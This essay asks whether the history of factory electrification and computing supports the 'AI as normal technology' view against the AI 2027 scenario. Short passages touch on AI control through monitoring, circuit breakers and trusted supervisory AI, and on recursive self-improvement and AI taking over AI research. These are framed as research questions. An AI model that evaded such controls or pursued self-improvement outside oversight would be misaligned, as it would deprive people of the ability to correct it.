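# Historical Technology Diffusion as Evidence That AI Is a Normal Technology

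## What the normal-technology view claims and where history enters

The normal-technology view holds that artificial intelligence will change economies and societies as a general-purpose technology, one that finds uses across most of an economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions in the sectors that adopt it. Steam power, electricity and the computer are the standard examples. Such technologies have tended to take decades to raise productivity much, and the view's best-known prediction is that AI will too. The name comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. Two weeks earlier, *AI 2027* had described a scenario in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI and soon far surpass human abilities. Many readers have since placed the two works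 at opposite ends of one scale.

A "normal" technology can have large effects. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the term to electricity and the internet, and their September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, puts their expectations for AI's effect on work towards the more aggressive end of economists' forecasts. Yascha Mounk, who interviewed Narayanan for Persuasion in 2026, objected that anything on the scale of electricity sounds rather abnormal. Narayanan replied that if AI remade the economy in a year or two, retraining and other ordinary policies would come too late, and governments could only prepare for mass joblessness. If the change takes decades, those policies can work, though he wants governments to respond faster than they did to social media.

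Narayanan and Kapoor offer "AI is normal technology" as a description, a prediction and a prescription. They describe present AI as a tool, and consider the picture of a humanlike intelligence neither accurate nor useful for understanding its social effects. They predict that transformative effects will arrive slowly, on "the timescale of decades". Their prescription is that people can and should stay in control of AI, which they think requires neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.

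Historical evidence can bear on the prediction, but much less on the prescription. The two overlap, however, because part of the predicted slowness comes from choices that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, such as keeping people in charge of consequential decisions. *Lab vs. Life*, a summary in the newsletter Second Thoughts that both men reviewed in draft, contrasts this overlap with *AI 2027*, which makes a forecast without endorsing the choices in its scenario.

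Narayanan and Kapoor also limit how far ahead their prediction reaches. They present it as a median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. They do not claim that AI progress will stop, and the world they describe contains AI far more advanced than today's. They say they do not know what comes after that world. They reason that someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial society but could not have foreseen electricity or computers.

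### From a new method to a changed economy

The prediction rests on four stages, which Narayanan and Kapoor adapt from diffusion-of-innovations theory, the study of how new practices spread through a population. *Invention* is the development of a new method, such as the large language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text to produce new text. *Innovation* is the development of a product that uses the method. *Adoption* is one person's or firm's decision to use the product. *Diffusion* is the product's spread through an economy, together with the changes in work, organisation and law that its use requires. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, describes a new version of a language model as an invention, a legal research tool that runs on it as an innovation, and the tool's widespread uptake by law firms as diffusion. A single firm's decision to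 buy the tool would be adoption.

Each stage has its own evidence and its own factors that slow it. In the slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, a World Bank talk that shares the essay's title, Narayanan compares the stages roughly as follows.

| Stage | Example | Evidence | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Herding among researchers |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much a product helps its users | The gap between capability and reliability |
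| Adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Diffusion | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

A good result at one stage is weak evidence about the next. GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam. That score measures a method, and a separate study is needed to find out whether lawyers work better with a product that uses GPT-4. Even if they do, legal services may not become cheaper.

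Narayanan and Kapoor argue that researchers slow invention by crowding around popular ideas, as they did when they sidelined neural networks for decades. They rely on this argument least, because they hold that the other stages would keep AI's impact slow even if methods improved at unlimited speed.

Proponents of the normal-technology view contrast two cases of innovation. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed about three hours of play against itself to surpass every human at chess. Self-driving cars also improve through a loop, in which better driving produces better data for further improvement, but they took more than two decades because safety limited how far developers could scale up each round of testing. On this view, the earlier stages of a technology's development depend on lessons from its use, so they can move only as fast as the later stages. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*,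 a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes this. It points out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months of irregular practice, and argues that the cars were held back by how much data their software needed to learn, which future software may need less of. Safety would still limit systems that learn as slowly as the cars did, but whether AI will keep learning that slowly is a question about machine learning that the history of past technologies cannot settle.

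Narayanan and Kapoor's discussion of adoption draws on their earlier list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these systems used statistical techniques that were already decades old, and none used the design behind modern language models. Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason, because it is hard to foresee how a complicated model will fail. For example, a sepsis detection tool from the company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

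The AI Futures Project regards this as a relic of the 2010s. It argues that a hospital had to buy that kind of software, install it and train the staff, whereas doctors now consult chatbots on their own, and the boldest users determine how fast adoption goes. This is a fair point about individuals, but it is weaker for diffusion, which requires changes to institutions that no single user can make. Narayanan and Kapoor note that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it have become clear.

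### The shape of adoption over time

Historians and economists need ways to put dates on these stages. An *adoption lag* is the time between a technology's invention and its first, or its widespread, use in a given place. An *adoption curve* plots the share of possible users who have taken up a technology against time, and it typically resembles a stretched letter S, slow at the start, steep in the middle and flat at the top. The simplest model with this shape supposes that people take up a technology after contact with someone who already has it. The rate of new adoption then depends both on the share *F* who use the technology and on the share 1 − *F* who do not:

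d*F*/d*t* = *kF*(1 − *F*), with the solution *F*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *m*)))

*k* sets the speed of adoption, and *m* is the year by which half of the possible users have adopted. Suppose *k* is 0.2 and *m* is 20, with years counted from the launch of the first product.

| Year | 0 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 2% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |

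Use rises from 10% to 90% of the population in 22 years. If the invention came 15 years before the product, the lag from invention to use by half the population is 35 years. Both figures describe the same technology, so a lag is hard to interpret without knowing which two events it is measured between.

Early observations are also a poor guide to the rest of the curve. Someone with ten years of data would struggle to distinguish the S-curve from pure exponential growth with the same starting point and rate *k*, because the S-curve reaches 12% in year 10 and the exponential reaches 13%. By year 20, the S-curve has reached 50% and the exponential 98%.

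The curve also shows the number of users, who differ in how much they use the technology. If half of all firms use a tool and each uses it for a tenth of its work, the tool is used for 5% of the work across all firms. Economists call the share of firms using the tool the extent of use, and the share of each firm's work done with it the intensity of use. Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's disagreement with people who think AI is spreading at record speed is about which of these to measure.

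More important for comparing technologies, the model does not explain what makes *k* large or small. It combines the effects of price, training, regulation and the cost of rebuilding a workplace into one number. Even a curve that fits electricity perfectly cannot be used to forecast AI adoption unless there is some reason to expect a similar *k*.

### Which claims rest on history

The chain of stages establishes their order but not how long they take. Everyone agrees that economic effects follow adoption, but the interval could be thirty years or thirty days. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their core thesis, that a long causal chain lies between capability and impact, as a very weak claim that strikes many readers as almost a tautology. The chain alone does not establish their much stronger claim that the process will take decades. Supporting that claim requires evidence about how long the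 later stages take, and most of that evidence comes from past technologies.

Steam is a typical case. According to an IMF article (2025), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam's effect on the nineteenth-century economy was slower and smaller than scholars had believed, with the gains arriving only after 1830. The sectors that used steam were at first too small a part of the economy to have much effect on the whole, and the full benefit also required a broad reorganisation that took time. Steam required moving workers into factories, and electrification, Narayanan's own analogy for AI, required redesigning the production line.

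The claim that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, rather than when they develop it, depends less on history. Narayanan and Kapoor cite cars and social media as technologies whose effects on society nobody could have predicted from the engineering alone, because those effects depended on how people used them. The claim is also close to true by definition, since a method that nobody uses changes nothing. Its weakness is that developers also use AI. The AI Futures Project expects the decisive adoption to happen inside AI companies, which apply their own models to AI research, face little regulation and have the skill to use each new model at once. AI could then have a large effect before it spreads through the wider economy, and studies of how factories or offices adopted earlier technologies would be little help in understanding that effect.

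Other parts of the view do not rely on the history of diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor argue on conceptual grounds that superintelligence, an AI that vastly exceeds human abilities across the board, is an incoherent idea as people usually conceive it. They argue that intelligence does not fit on a single scale from animals through humans to machines, and that what matters for AI's impact is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which people have gained through tools. They add that much of the error in tasks such as forecasting elections is unavoidable, so skilled people already perform near the limit.

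They also hold that people can control AI without first solving alignment, the problem of making a system's own aims match human ones. Their methods include monitoring, circuit breakers that stop a system when it leaves set bounds, and simpler, more trusted AI systems that supervise others. These are claims for philosophers and engineers to test, and better data on how technologies like the tractor spread would neither support nor weaken them.

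Narayanan and Kapoor draw much the same line in their September 2025 guide. They describe their arguments about the economy and about safety as "largely different", and conclude that a reader can coherently accept either set while rejecting the other or staying undecided about it. But this holds only if the reader has already granted a few basic premises, notably that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible. Someone who accepts the economic argument because of electricity's history has therefore also accepted a premise for which that history provides no evidence.

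### A default and its assumption

The guide ends by recommending the framework as a "historically grounded default" against which people can compare accounts that treat AI as an exception. A default is the position one holds before looking at particular evidence, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever says that this case differs. In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that AI differs from past technologies in obvious ways, but they openly assume that it is similar enough for the established patterns of diffusion to apply unless specific evidence shows otherwise.

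It is less clear how specific evidence could overturn the default. Narayanan and Kapoor tell readers not to adopt their view because a model disappoints, as many felt OpenAI's GPT-5 did in 2025, or abandon it because of a breakthrough. Their forecast of slow impact already allows for rapid progress in capabilities, because many of the limits on impact lie outside the AI system. Yet they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. Whether that happens is a question for machine-learning research.

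So does history lend the claim of slow change any support that would stand whatever machine-learning research shows?

One simple answer is yes. The data are about factories, offices and railways, and discoveries about neural networks can't change how long mill owners took to give up steam. Managers, regulators and customers slowed earlier technologies, and AI adoption depends on them too. On this view, one can also test the evidence by observing the economy. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate in Asterisk with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan argued that the claim that the outside world limits AI's speed is testable, although it is too broad to turn into a single forecasting question.

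The slow adoption of electric power in factories is evidence about AI only if AI is like the dynamo, the generator that supplied that power, and whether it is depends on what AI can do. A LessWrong post, *ai is not normal technology*, accepts that AI's impacts may arrive gradually at first but argues that this doesn't make AI a normal technology. Economists have not agreed on the comparison either. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) asks whether generative AI is like the light bulb, which raised productivity only until everybody had one, or like the dynamo or the microscope, whose effects on growth lasted longer. It treats generative AI's effect on innovation as an open question. According to Second Thoughts, employers in earlier waves had to restructure jobs to suit the technology, whereas a sufficiently flexible AI might adapt itself to the job. If it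 did, one of the main reasons factories took so long to adopt electric power would not apply to AI.

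## Case histories of factory electrification

Economists who write about general-purpose technologies often cite the electrification of American factories. Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a manufacturer probably first ran machinery with it a year later, but manufacturing productivity did not surge until the 1920s. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, reconstructed this period from the papers and trade journals of engineers who took part in the change.

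### From one engine to many motors

In a steam-powered factory of the 1880s, a single engine drove every machine. It turned line shafts, iron or steel rods about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter countershafts and from there to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts regardless of the order of the work. The shafts turned from morning to night even when few machines were in use, and by contemporary estimates turning them took between a third and three quarters of the engine's power. If the engine failed, work stopped throughout the factory. Belts between floors ran through holes in the ceilings, and fire could spread through the same holes.

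The first owners to buy large motors put them where the engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in the mid-1890s, the motors sat in the basement near the old engines, and one of them turned the shafts for 1,200 looms. Power came over wires from a dam upriver. Electric drive was clean and steady, which mattered to printers and cloth makers, and it saved money for small workshops, whose little steam engines wasted fuel. But every shaft, belt and row of machines stayed where it was. Devine treats this as an understandable choice, since the shafts were already there, manufacturers knew their faults, and a motor required changes at only one end of the system. One shoe factory in Maine kept this arrangement until 1962.

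In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding recommended what became known as group drive, in which each group of machines has its own motor and short shaft. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, soon had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting across perhaps 40 departments, and its managers could stop one department without stopping the others. Group drive also allowed new building layouts. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company put up a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, which would have been hard to power with belts from a central shaft. Owners could also close rooms off against fire, so many paid lower insurance premiums.

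Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. Since fuel made up about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a finished product, the saving came to less than 1% of total cost. An owner who thought of electricity as a way to save coal had little reason to switch quickly.

Unit drive, with one motor on each machine, eliminated the shafts. Manufacturers could now place machines in the order of the work and move one without disturbing the others. With the space overhead clear, cranes could carry heavy pieces anywhere in the plant. Roofs no longer had to support the shafting, so builders could make them lighter and put in skylights. A breakdown stopped only one machine. The US Government Printing Office found room for forty more presses without adding floor area.

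Unit drive needed more motors and often five to seven times as much motor capacity, because each motor had to meet the peak demand of its own machine, whereas a group motor had to meet only the average demand of its machines. Manufacturers came to think this a minor drawback. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports of output rising by 20 or 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. The reports came from firms that had chosen to electrify and wanted to talk about it at engineers' meetings, so they probably overstate the average gain. Even a third of that gain would have been worth far more than the savings on coal.

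The earlier change from water power to steam had required no comparable reorganisation, because both sources turned the same shafts. According to Devine, manufacturers chose steam mainly for its cost and its availability in any place and season. Electricity was slow to pay off because it required factories to reorganise, which not every new source of power does.

### Why owners waited

The simplest reason for delay was that the old factories still worked. Suppose a steam factory costs $100,000 a year to run, while a new electric factory with the same output would cost $80,000, plus $30,000 a year in interest and depreciation on the building and motors. Someone without a factory would choose the electric one, because a new steam factory would also carry interest and depreciation. Someone who owns the steam factory has already paid for it, so they compare $100,000 with $110,000 and keep it.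 Both choices are sensible, and the owner has reason to switch only once repairs become expensive enough, or electricity cheap enough, to close the gap.

David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, argue that adoption was slow before the 1920s mainly because it was unprofitable to replace plants that still worked. Devine's evidence on who bought electricity is consistent with this explanation. Few manufacturers would write off working equipment early, and utilities sold electricity more easily to firms putting up new buildings. Group drive appealed to existing firms partly because they could add motors without rebuilding the plant, but the old layout then limited their gains.

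Power was also expensive. In 1891 the engineer Louis Bell reported that electricity was usually cheaper than steam for small amounts of power, but large users still did better with their own engines. Many factories that wanted motors had to generate their own electricity, which ran 64% of factory motor capacity in 1909. Ten years later utilities supplied 57%. Steam turbines contributed to this shift by making large power stations much cheaper per unit of output. David and Wright add that utilities largely escaped regulation by town governments, which helped investment flow into regional networks. The real price of utility power fell substantially after 1914–17.

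Suitable machines and skilled people were scarce too. In 1901 makers of machine tools did not generally build them for direct connection to a motor. By 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted 30% of their range, but a 1928 textbook still described the built-in motor as a trend. Alternating-current motors were cheap and needed little attention, but their speed was hard to vary, so they were unsuitable for many jobs until factories adopted more specialised machines. Firms also needed help using motors. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and do the engineering and installation for free, because simply attaching motors to machines would not automatically raise output. Devine does not mention a shortage of architects, though a plant designed around electrical wiring needed a different building from one designed around shafts.

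Some of these obstacles lay with the users and others with an unfinished product, so the length of the delay depends on the starting date. Electric motors reached half of factory power capacity shortly before 1919. That was about 35 years after the first factory motors, most of which were tiny, about 26 years after Westinghouse began to sell the alternating-current motor, and at most five years after utility power became cheap. People who cite electricity as evidence that diffusion takes forty years are counting both the time engineers needed to produce good motors, suitable machine tools and cheap power, and the time managers needed to change their factories.

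### The turn in the 1920s

Devine took his productivity figures from the economist John Kendrick, with each index set to 100 in 1879.

| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per man-hour | Output per unit of capital | Power capacity per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146.2 | 69.9 | 74.9 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 166.5 | 59.4 | 76.0 |
| 1919 | 53% | 186.6 | 48.9 | 70.5 |
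| 1929 | 78% | 321.5 | 74.5 | 96.2 |

The yearly growth of output per man-hour follows from the ratio of two entries ten years apart:

1909–19: (186.6 / 166.5)^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 1.1%

1919–29: (321.5 / 186.6)^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 5.6%

Capital productivity fell by 18% between 1909 and 1919, then rose by 52% in the next ten years and almost regained its 1889 level of 77.5. Over the 1920s, factories raised output by 64% with 5% fewer hours of work and only 8% more capital.

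Total factor productivity growth is roughly the average of labour and capital productivity growth, weighted by each factor's share of income. With illustrative shares of 0.7 for labour and 0.3 for capital, the earlier decade gives 0.7 × 1.1 − 0.3 × 1.9 ≈ 0.2% a year, and the later one 0.7 × 5.6 + 0.3 × 4.3 ≈ 5.2%. David and Wright's own figures are 0.2% and 5.3%. Researchers in this literature are trying to explain this acceleration of about five percentage points.

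The electric share of factory drive cannot alone explain the timing of productivity growth. The share rose by 28 percentage points in the decade when productivity grew slowly and by 25 in the decade when it grew rapidly. It measures how much of the machinery ran on electricity, but does not distinguish a motor that turned an old shaft from one that drove its own lathe. Devine's explanation is that unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, became the usual method only after the First World War.

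Nobody collected statistics on drive systems, so he had to infer the date. Engineers were still debating the merits of group drive in 1926, machines designed for their own motors were rare before the war, and utilities had not yet reached most factories. The last column of the table also supports his date. Power capacity per unit of capital barely changed for thirty years, then rose by more than a third in the 1920s, as one would expect if factories were fitting many more motors to the same machines. Other kinds of mechanisation could also have caused the rise, so the dating is persuasive but not certain.

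The Stanford economic historian Paul David wrote in *Computer And Dynamo* (1989) that people in 1900 might have seen dynamos "everywhere but in the economic statistics", deliberately echoing complaints about computers in his own time. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), he also measured the connection between motors and productivity. According to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an online guide to the article, the growth of electric motor capacity accounts for about half of the five-point acceleration in productivity.

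Half of the five-point acceleration is more than twice the rate at which manufacturing productivity had been growing before the war. However, "accounts for" has a limited meaning in this kind of statistical comparison. If industries that added more motors also sped up more, researchers can estimate how much acceleration goes with a given increase in motors. But industries that invested heavily in the 1920s acquired new buildings, better machines and new management methods along with their motors, so the estimate for motors includes part of the effect of these other changes. Even if motors caused the entire half attributed to them, the other half of the acceleration has no connection to motors.

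### Labour, investment and the war

David returned to the subject with Gavin Wright, also of Stanford, and concluded that electricity was only part of the cause. They first asked whether a few industries had produced the productivity surge, and found that it was widespread. The economist Arnold Harberger had compared growth across the whole economy to yeast, and growth that appears unpredictably in particular firms and industries to mushrooms. The surge fit the first description. Productivity accelerated in 13 of the 14 major manufacturing groups, and the exception, transportation equipment, had already grown exceptionally fast in the previous decade. The ratio of capital to output fell in 15 of 17 groups during the 1920s, after rising in all 17 between 1899 and 1909.

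The cause must have affected almost every industry, as both electricity and changes in the labour market did. More than a million European immigrants a year had arrived in the decade before 1914. The war stopped this immigration, and legislation in the early 1920s kept most of it from resuming. Hourly industrial wages, relative to the general price level, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. Employers became more selective in hiring, and fewer workers left their jobs.

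In the 1920s, the industries with the largest gains in output per worker also tended to have the largest gains in output per unit of capital. If firms had simply replaced expensive workers with machines, output per unit of capital would have fallen. David and Wright think these gains strengthened each other. Faster and more reliable movement of materials made each hour of work produce more, and because one stoppage could disrupt many other operations, employers had a reason to keep experienced, dependable workers. High investment during the decade also helped by paying for the new buildings in which unit drive worked best. Ford's assembly line spread quickly in these years too, partly because the company was happy to explain it to anyone.

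The economist Richard Langlois also notes that the productivity growth of the 1920s was spread widely across sectors, in a passage from his 2023 history of the American corporation quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023). He thinks America's tolerance for creative destruction, the replacement of old firms and methods by new ones, may explain it better than electrification or the car. Widespread growth is also used as evidence for a general-purpose technology, but it cannot settle the matter, because a permissive business climate and a new source of power would both affect every industry.

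Economists also dispute the date of the surge. Ristuccia and Solomou (2002), in *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity*, use a statistical filter to separate the long-run trend of American labour productivity from booms and slumps. They place the acceleration between 1906 and 1924 and attribute part of the rapid growth of the 1920s to the business cycle. If they are right, productivity began to improve while most electric motors were still turning shafts, which makes Devine's argument that the gains came only with unit drive somewhat weaker. But Kendrick's figures show no improvement between 1909 and 1919, and a method that estimates a gradually changing trend may spread a sudden jump over the years before it. David and Wright, who also tested for the business cycle, found that trend growth in labour productivity still rose from 1.5% a year in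 1899–1914 to 5.1% in 1919–29.

### Britain, Japan and Germany

If electricity caused the American productivity surge, other countries should have had one when they electrified. David and Wright looked at Britain and Japan. In British manufacturing, total factor productivity grew by 0.6% a year before 1914 and 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937, and the ratio of capital to output fell in every group of industries, as it had in most American ones. Parliament set up a central electricity board in 1926, most of the national grid was complete by 1933, and productivity grew faster after 1929 than before. This timing is consistent with electricity as the cause, although the British gain was much smaller than the American one.

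By 1930, Japan's factories were more electrified than America's, despite relying entirely on foreign technology. Many had never used steam. Small weaving and match-making workshops went straight from hand work to electric motors, so they had no engines or shafts to write off.

Ristuccia and Solomou added Germany and compared the growth of labour productivity in all four countries.

| Country | Earlier period | Growth per year | Later period | Growth per year |
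|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1889–1906 | 1.3% | 1906–1929 | 2.2% |
| Britain | 1870–1913 | 1.3% | 1929–1937 | 2.5% |
| Japan | 1896–1927 | 0.9% | 1927–1938 | 3.1% |
| Germany | 1885–1913 | 2.1% | 1925–1938 | 2.8% |

In 1925 British and German factories used about as much electricity per worker as American factories had in 1912. Ristuccia and Solomou therefore expected productivity gains to come ten to fifteen years later in Europe than in America, and in Britain they did. German productivity growth looks faster in the later period, but it had been nearly as fast in 1885–95 and 1902–13, before electricity could have had much effect, so they find no lasting acceleration. They attribute this to the lost war, hyperinflation, the depression and a heavily regulated economy, and conclude that electricity was possibly necessary for an acceleration but certainly not sufficient.

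The comparison covers only four countries, and one of them is treated as an exception because of special circumstances. Whether Japan confirms the American pattern also depends on which productivity series one trusts. David and Wright rely on estimates in which total factor productivity grew fastest in the 1920s, at 4.3% a year, whereas in Ristuccia and Solomou's labour productivity figures, growth was slowest between 1916 and 1927 and surged afterwards. David and Wright acknowledge that an older set of estimates also shows slow growth in the 1920s.

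Even the speed of adoption depends on the measure. David and Wright report that by the end of the 1930s electric power had spread about as far in British manufacturing as in American. Ristuccia and Solomou find that American manufacturing still used far more electricity per worker, and that Britain in 1938 had reached roughly the American level of the early 1920s. Both findings can be true if the first concerns how widely factories used electricity and the second how much they used, and the amount used is probably more relevant to output.

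### Whether electricity fits the general pattern

In 2002, Ristuccia and Solomou thought electricity could persuasively explain the growth of manufacturing productivity across the industrial world. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2014) added France and new data on electricity use, and reported no general boost to productivity from the spread of electric power. It concluded that gains varied so widely across countries and industries that knowing a general-purpose technology is spreading is of limited help in predicting growth. This is the most damaging result for using electricity as a template, since the researchers began with the opposite view. It does not contradict Devine, whose account suggests gains only where firms reorganised.

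Researchers also disagree about whether electricity was a general-purpose technology. Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas tested this in 2004 with historical patent citations (later patents' references to earlier ones), which can indicate how many fields build on an invention. Petralia (2018), in a draft on how to identify such technologies, reports that Moser and Nicholas used patents belonging to publicly traded companies in the 1920s and rejected the hypothesis. Petralia considers the evidence inconclusive, because either no technology meets theorists' criteria or patents are a poor way to check them. Jovanovic and Rousseau, in *General Purpose Technologies*, call electricity and information technology perhaps the two most important examples so far.

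The patent test is less relevant to the delay than it might seem, because it measures whether electricity prompted inventions in other fields. The factories Devine described gained from new floor plans, which didn't require patents. Still, the dispute shows how loosely economists use the term "general-purpose technology". David and Wright worry that lists of these technologies have grown so long that the entries may not all have been revolutionary. If economists are unsure whether even electricity belongs, calling AI a general-purpose technology is weak evidence about how fast it will spread.

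### What one country's record can show about cause

American manufacturing had one productivity surge, and in the fifteen years up to 1929 it also had cheap utility power, unit drive, the end of mass immigration, a jump in wages, the assembly line and an investment boom. We cannot tell from a single national series how much each contributed. If the investment boom had come in 1905, or immigration had continued, the surge might have been earlier, smaller or absent.

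David's link between motors and productivity across industries is stronger evidence than the fact that the two rose together in national totals, because all American industries faced the same immigration laws and general business conditions. But comparing industries leaves out the effects of whatever they had in common, and the simultaneous acceleration of productivity growth in 13 of 14 industry groups suggests that common conditions mattered a great deal.

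Comparisons between countries support the explanation that existing plant slowed electrification, but they don't support treating the length of the American delay as a general rule. If existing plant was the obstacle, people with no old equipment should have adopted sooner, and they did, both in Japan's small workshops and among American firms putting up new buildings. But Britain and Japan could copy methods that Americans had spent decades working out. David and Wright also suspect that the First World War held back investment in American factories, in which case part of the delay had nothing to do with electricity.

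David warned in 1989 that the comparison between the dynamo and the computer has many limitations if readers take it very literally, and he described the transition from one technology to the next as dependent on its particular history. Electrification is good evidence for the normal-technology view's claim that users can take decades to rebuild around a plainly superior technology. It is much weaker evidence that another technology will also take decades, because the delay depended on how many usable buildings and machines owners had to scrap, how soon power became cheap, and when a boom provided the money for new buildings.

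## Computers and the test of the electricity comparison

Historians explained the slow payoff of electric power long after the delay had ended. Economists could apply the same explanation to computers while their payoff was still delayed, and then wait to see what happened.

The economist Robert Solow (1987) described the delay in *We'd Better Watch Out*, a review of a book about American manufacturing: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." According to Triplett (1998), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox*, American output per hour grew by 2.9% a year from 1948 to 1973 and by 1.1% a year after that, while annual growth in total factor productivity fell from 1.9% to 0.2%. Yet by 1997 American firms spent 34% of their equipment budgets on information processing and 22% on industrial machinery.

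Solow's remark combines two questions: why productivity growth fell after 1973, and why computers had not revived it. The economist Zvi Griliches, whom Triplett quotes, thought the slowdown was "not a computer problem". If he was right, computers may have contributed to productivity growth all along while something else reduced the total.

David's 1990 article offered a historical answer to the second question. In a passage quoted by Pethokoukis (2023) in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, David pointed out that an observer in 1900 was as far in time from Edison's first lamps and power stations as readers in 1990 were from the memory chip (1969) and the microprocessor (1970). In 1900, only about 3% of American homes had electric light, and the surge in factory productivity was still two decades away.

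### Was anything delayed?

Before asking whether David was right about the delay, one has to ask whether there was one. Economists usually measure the effect of computers by growth accounting, which divides the growth of output among the inputs:

growth of output = *s*₁*g*₁ + *s*₂*g*₂ + *s*₃*g*₃ + growth of total factor productivity

Here *g* is the growth rate of an input and *s* is its share of total income, for computers (1), other capital (2) and labour (3). An input with a small share cannot contribute much, however fast it grows. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, cites estimates by Daniel Sichel for 1987–93, when computer hardware earned about 0.9% of national income and grew by 17% a year, and software earned 0.7% and grew by 15%:

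0.009 × 17 + 0.007 × 15 ≈ 0.26 percentage points of growth a year

Firms do not pay themselves rent for their own computers, so economists have to estimate computers' share of income. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, assume that every kind of capital earns the same net return. Under this assumption, a personal computer in 1997 had to earn a gross return of 68% a year: about 4% for the net return, 30% for depreciation and 34% for the fall in its price. A computer with a gross return of 60% a year was therefore losing money.

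Triplett thinks computers' small share of the capital stock explains much of the paradox. Computers accounted for about 14% of equipment investment in 1997, but firms discarded them so quickly that they never exceeded about 2% of the stock. In earlier work, Oliner and Sichel also tried assuming that computers earned far more than other capital, but this raised computers' estimated contribution to growth only from 0.2 percentage points a year to 0.3 or 0.4. On this account, firms bought computers because the machines were cheap and benefited from them without delay, but the benefit was small because firms did not yet own many.

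Another argument against the delay is that the statistics missed gains computers were already producing. Griliches observed that more than 70% of private computer investment went into trade, finance, property and other services, where statisticians struggle to define a unit of output. For example, according to research Triplett cites, a cash machine transaction costs about half as much as one with a human teller, but customers make about twice as many, so the bank saves almost nothing. Customers gain convenience, but banks mostly do not charge for it and the statistics omit it.

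These omissions are real, but they can explain a slowdown only if they grew at about the time it began. David checked whether the economy's shift towards services that are hard to measure could have had this effect, and found that it accounted for less than 12% of the slowdown in output per hour. He was more open to the possibility that statisticians were missing a growing stream of new products. By rough figures, new items rose from 9% to 46% of the products stocked by an average American supermarket between 1975 and 1992. Triplett had already looked at the same industry and reported that the total number of products grew much faster before 1972 than after. The two measures differ because a shop can replace its products quickly without stocking more of them. Triplett's guess is that correcting for poor measurement would help resolve the paradox but would not be enough, and David's calculations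 do not contradict this.

### The acceleration and its accounts

From the end of 1995 to the end of 1999, output per hour in American business outside farming grew by about 2.75% a year, nearly double its average over the previous 25 years. Oliner and Sichel had argued in 1994 that there was no puzzle about computers, "just unrealistic expectations" (as they later put it). Real business investment in computers had more than quadrupled since 1995. They now repeated their calculation and credited information technology with about two thirds of the one-percentage-point rise in productivity growth between the first and second halves of the decade.

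That two thirds combines the gains from making information technology with the gains from using it. Makers of computers and chips became much more efficient, which raised total factor productivity in their own industry without anyone else changing how they worked. Other firms bought the cheaper machines, which raised output per hour because each worker had more equipment. Dale Jorgenson, who with Kevin Stiroh had produced the other main set of estimates for the 1980s, emphasised that this second gain is ordinary substitution, in which firms use more of something whose price has collapsed and less of other things.

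David's factory owners gained differently, by rearranging the work to get more from labour and capital together. Growth accountants would record that gain as total factor productivity outside the computer industry. In Oliner and Sichel's figures for the late 1990s, such gains would have to fall within the remaining third, along with everything else unexplained. So the surge people cite as vindicating David consisted mostly of gains that firms could have had without any reorganisation. However, growth accountants assume that computers earn a normal return, so if reorganisation made computers unusually productive, the method would not attribute the extra to computers.

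The years after 2000 seem to fit David's comparison better. The technology sector collapsed, firms cut their spending on computers, and many analysts expected productivity growth to fall, but it rose further. *Explaining a Productive Decade* (Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh, 2007) found that both the making and the use of information technology contributed less to productivity growth after 2000, and that growth still rose mainly because total factor productivity grew faster in the rest of the economy. This is roughly what one would expect if firms had bought their equipment in the late 1990s and learned to use it a few years later.

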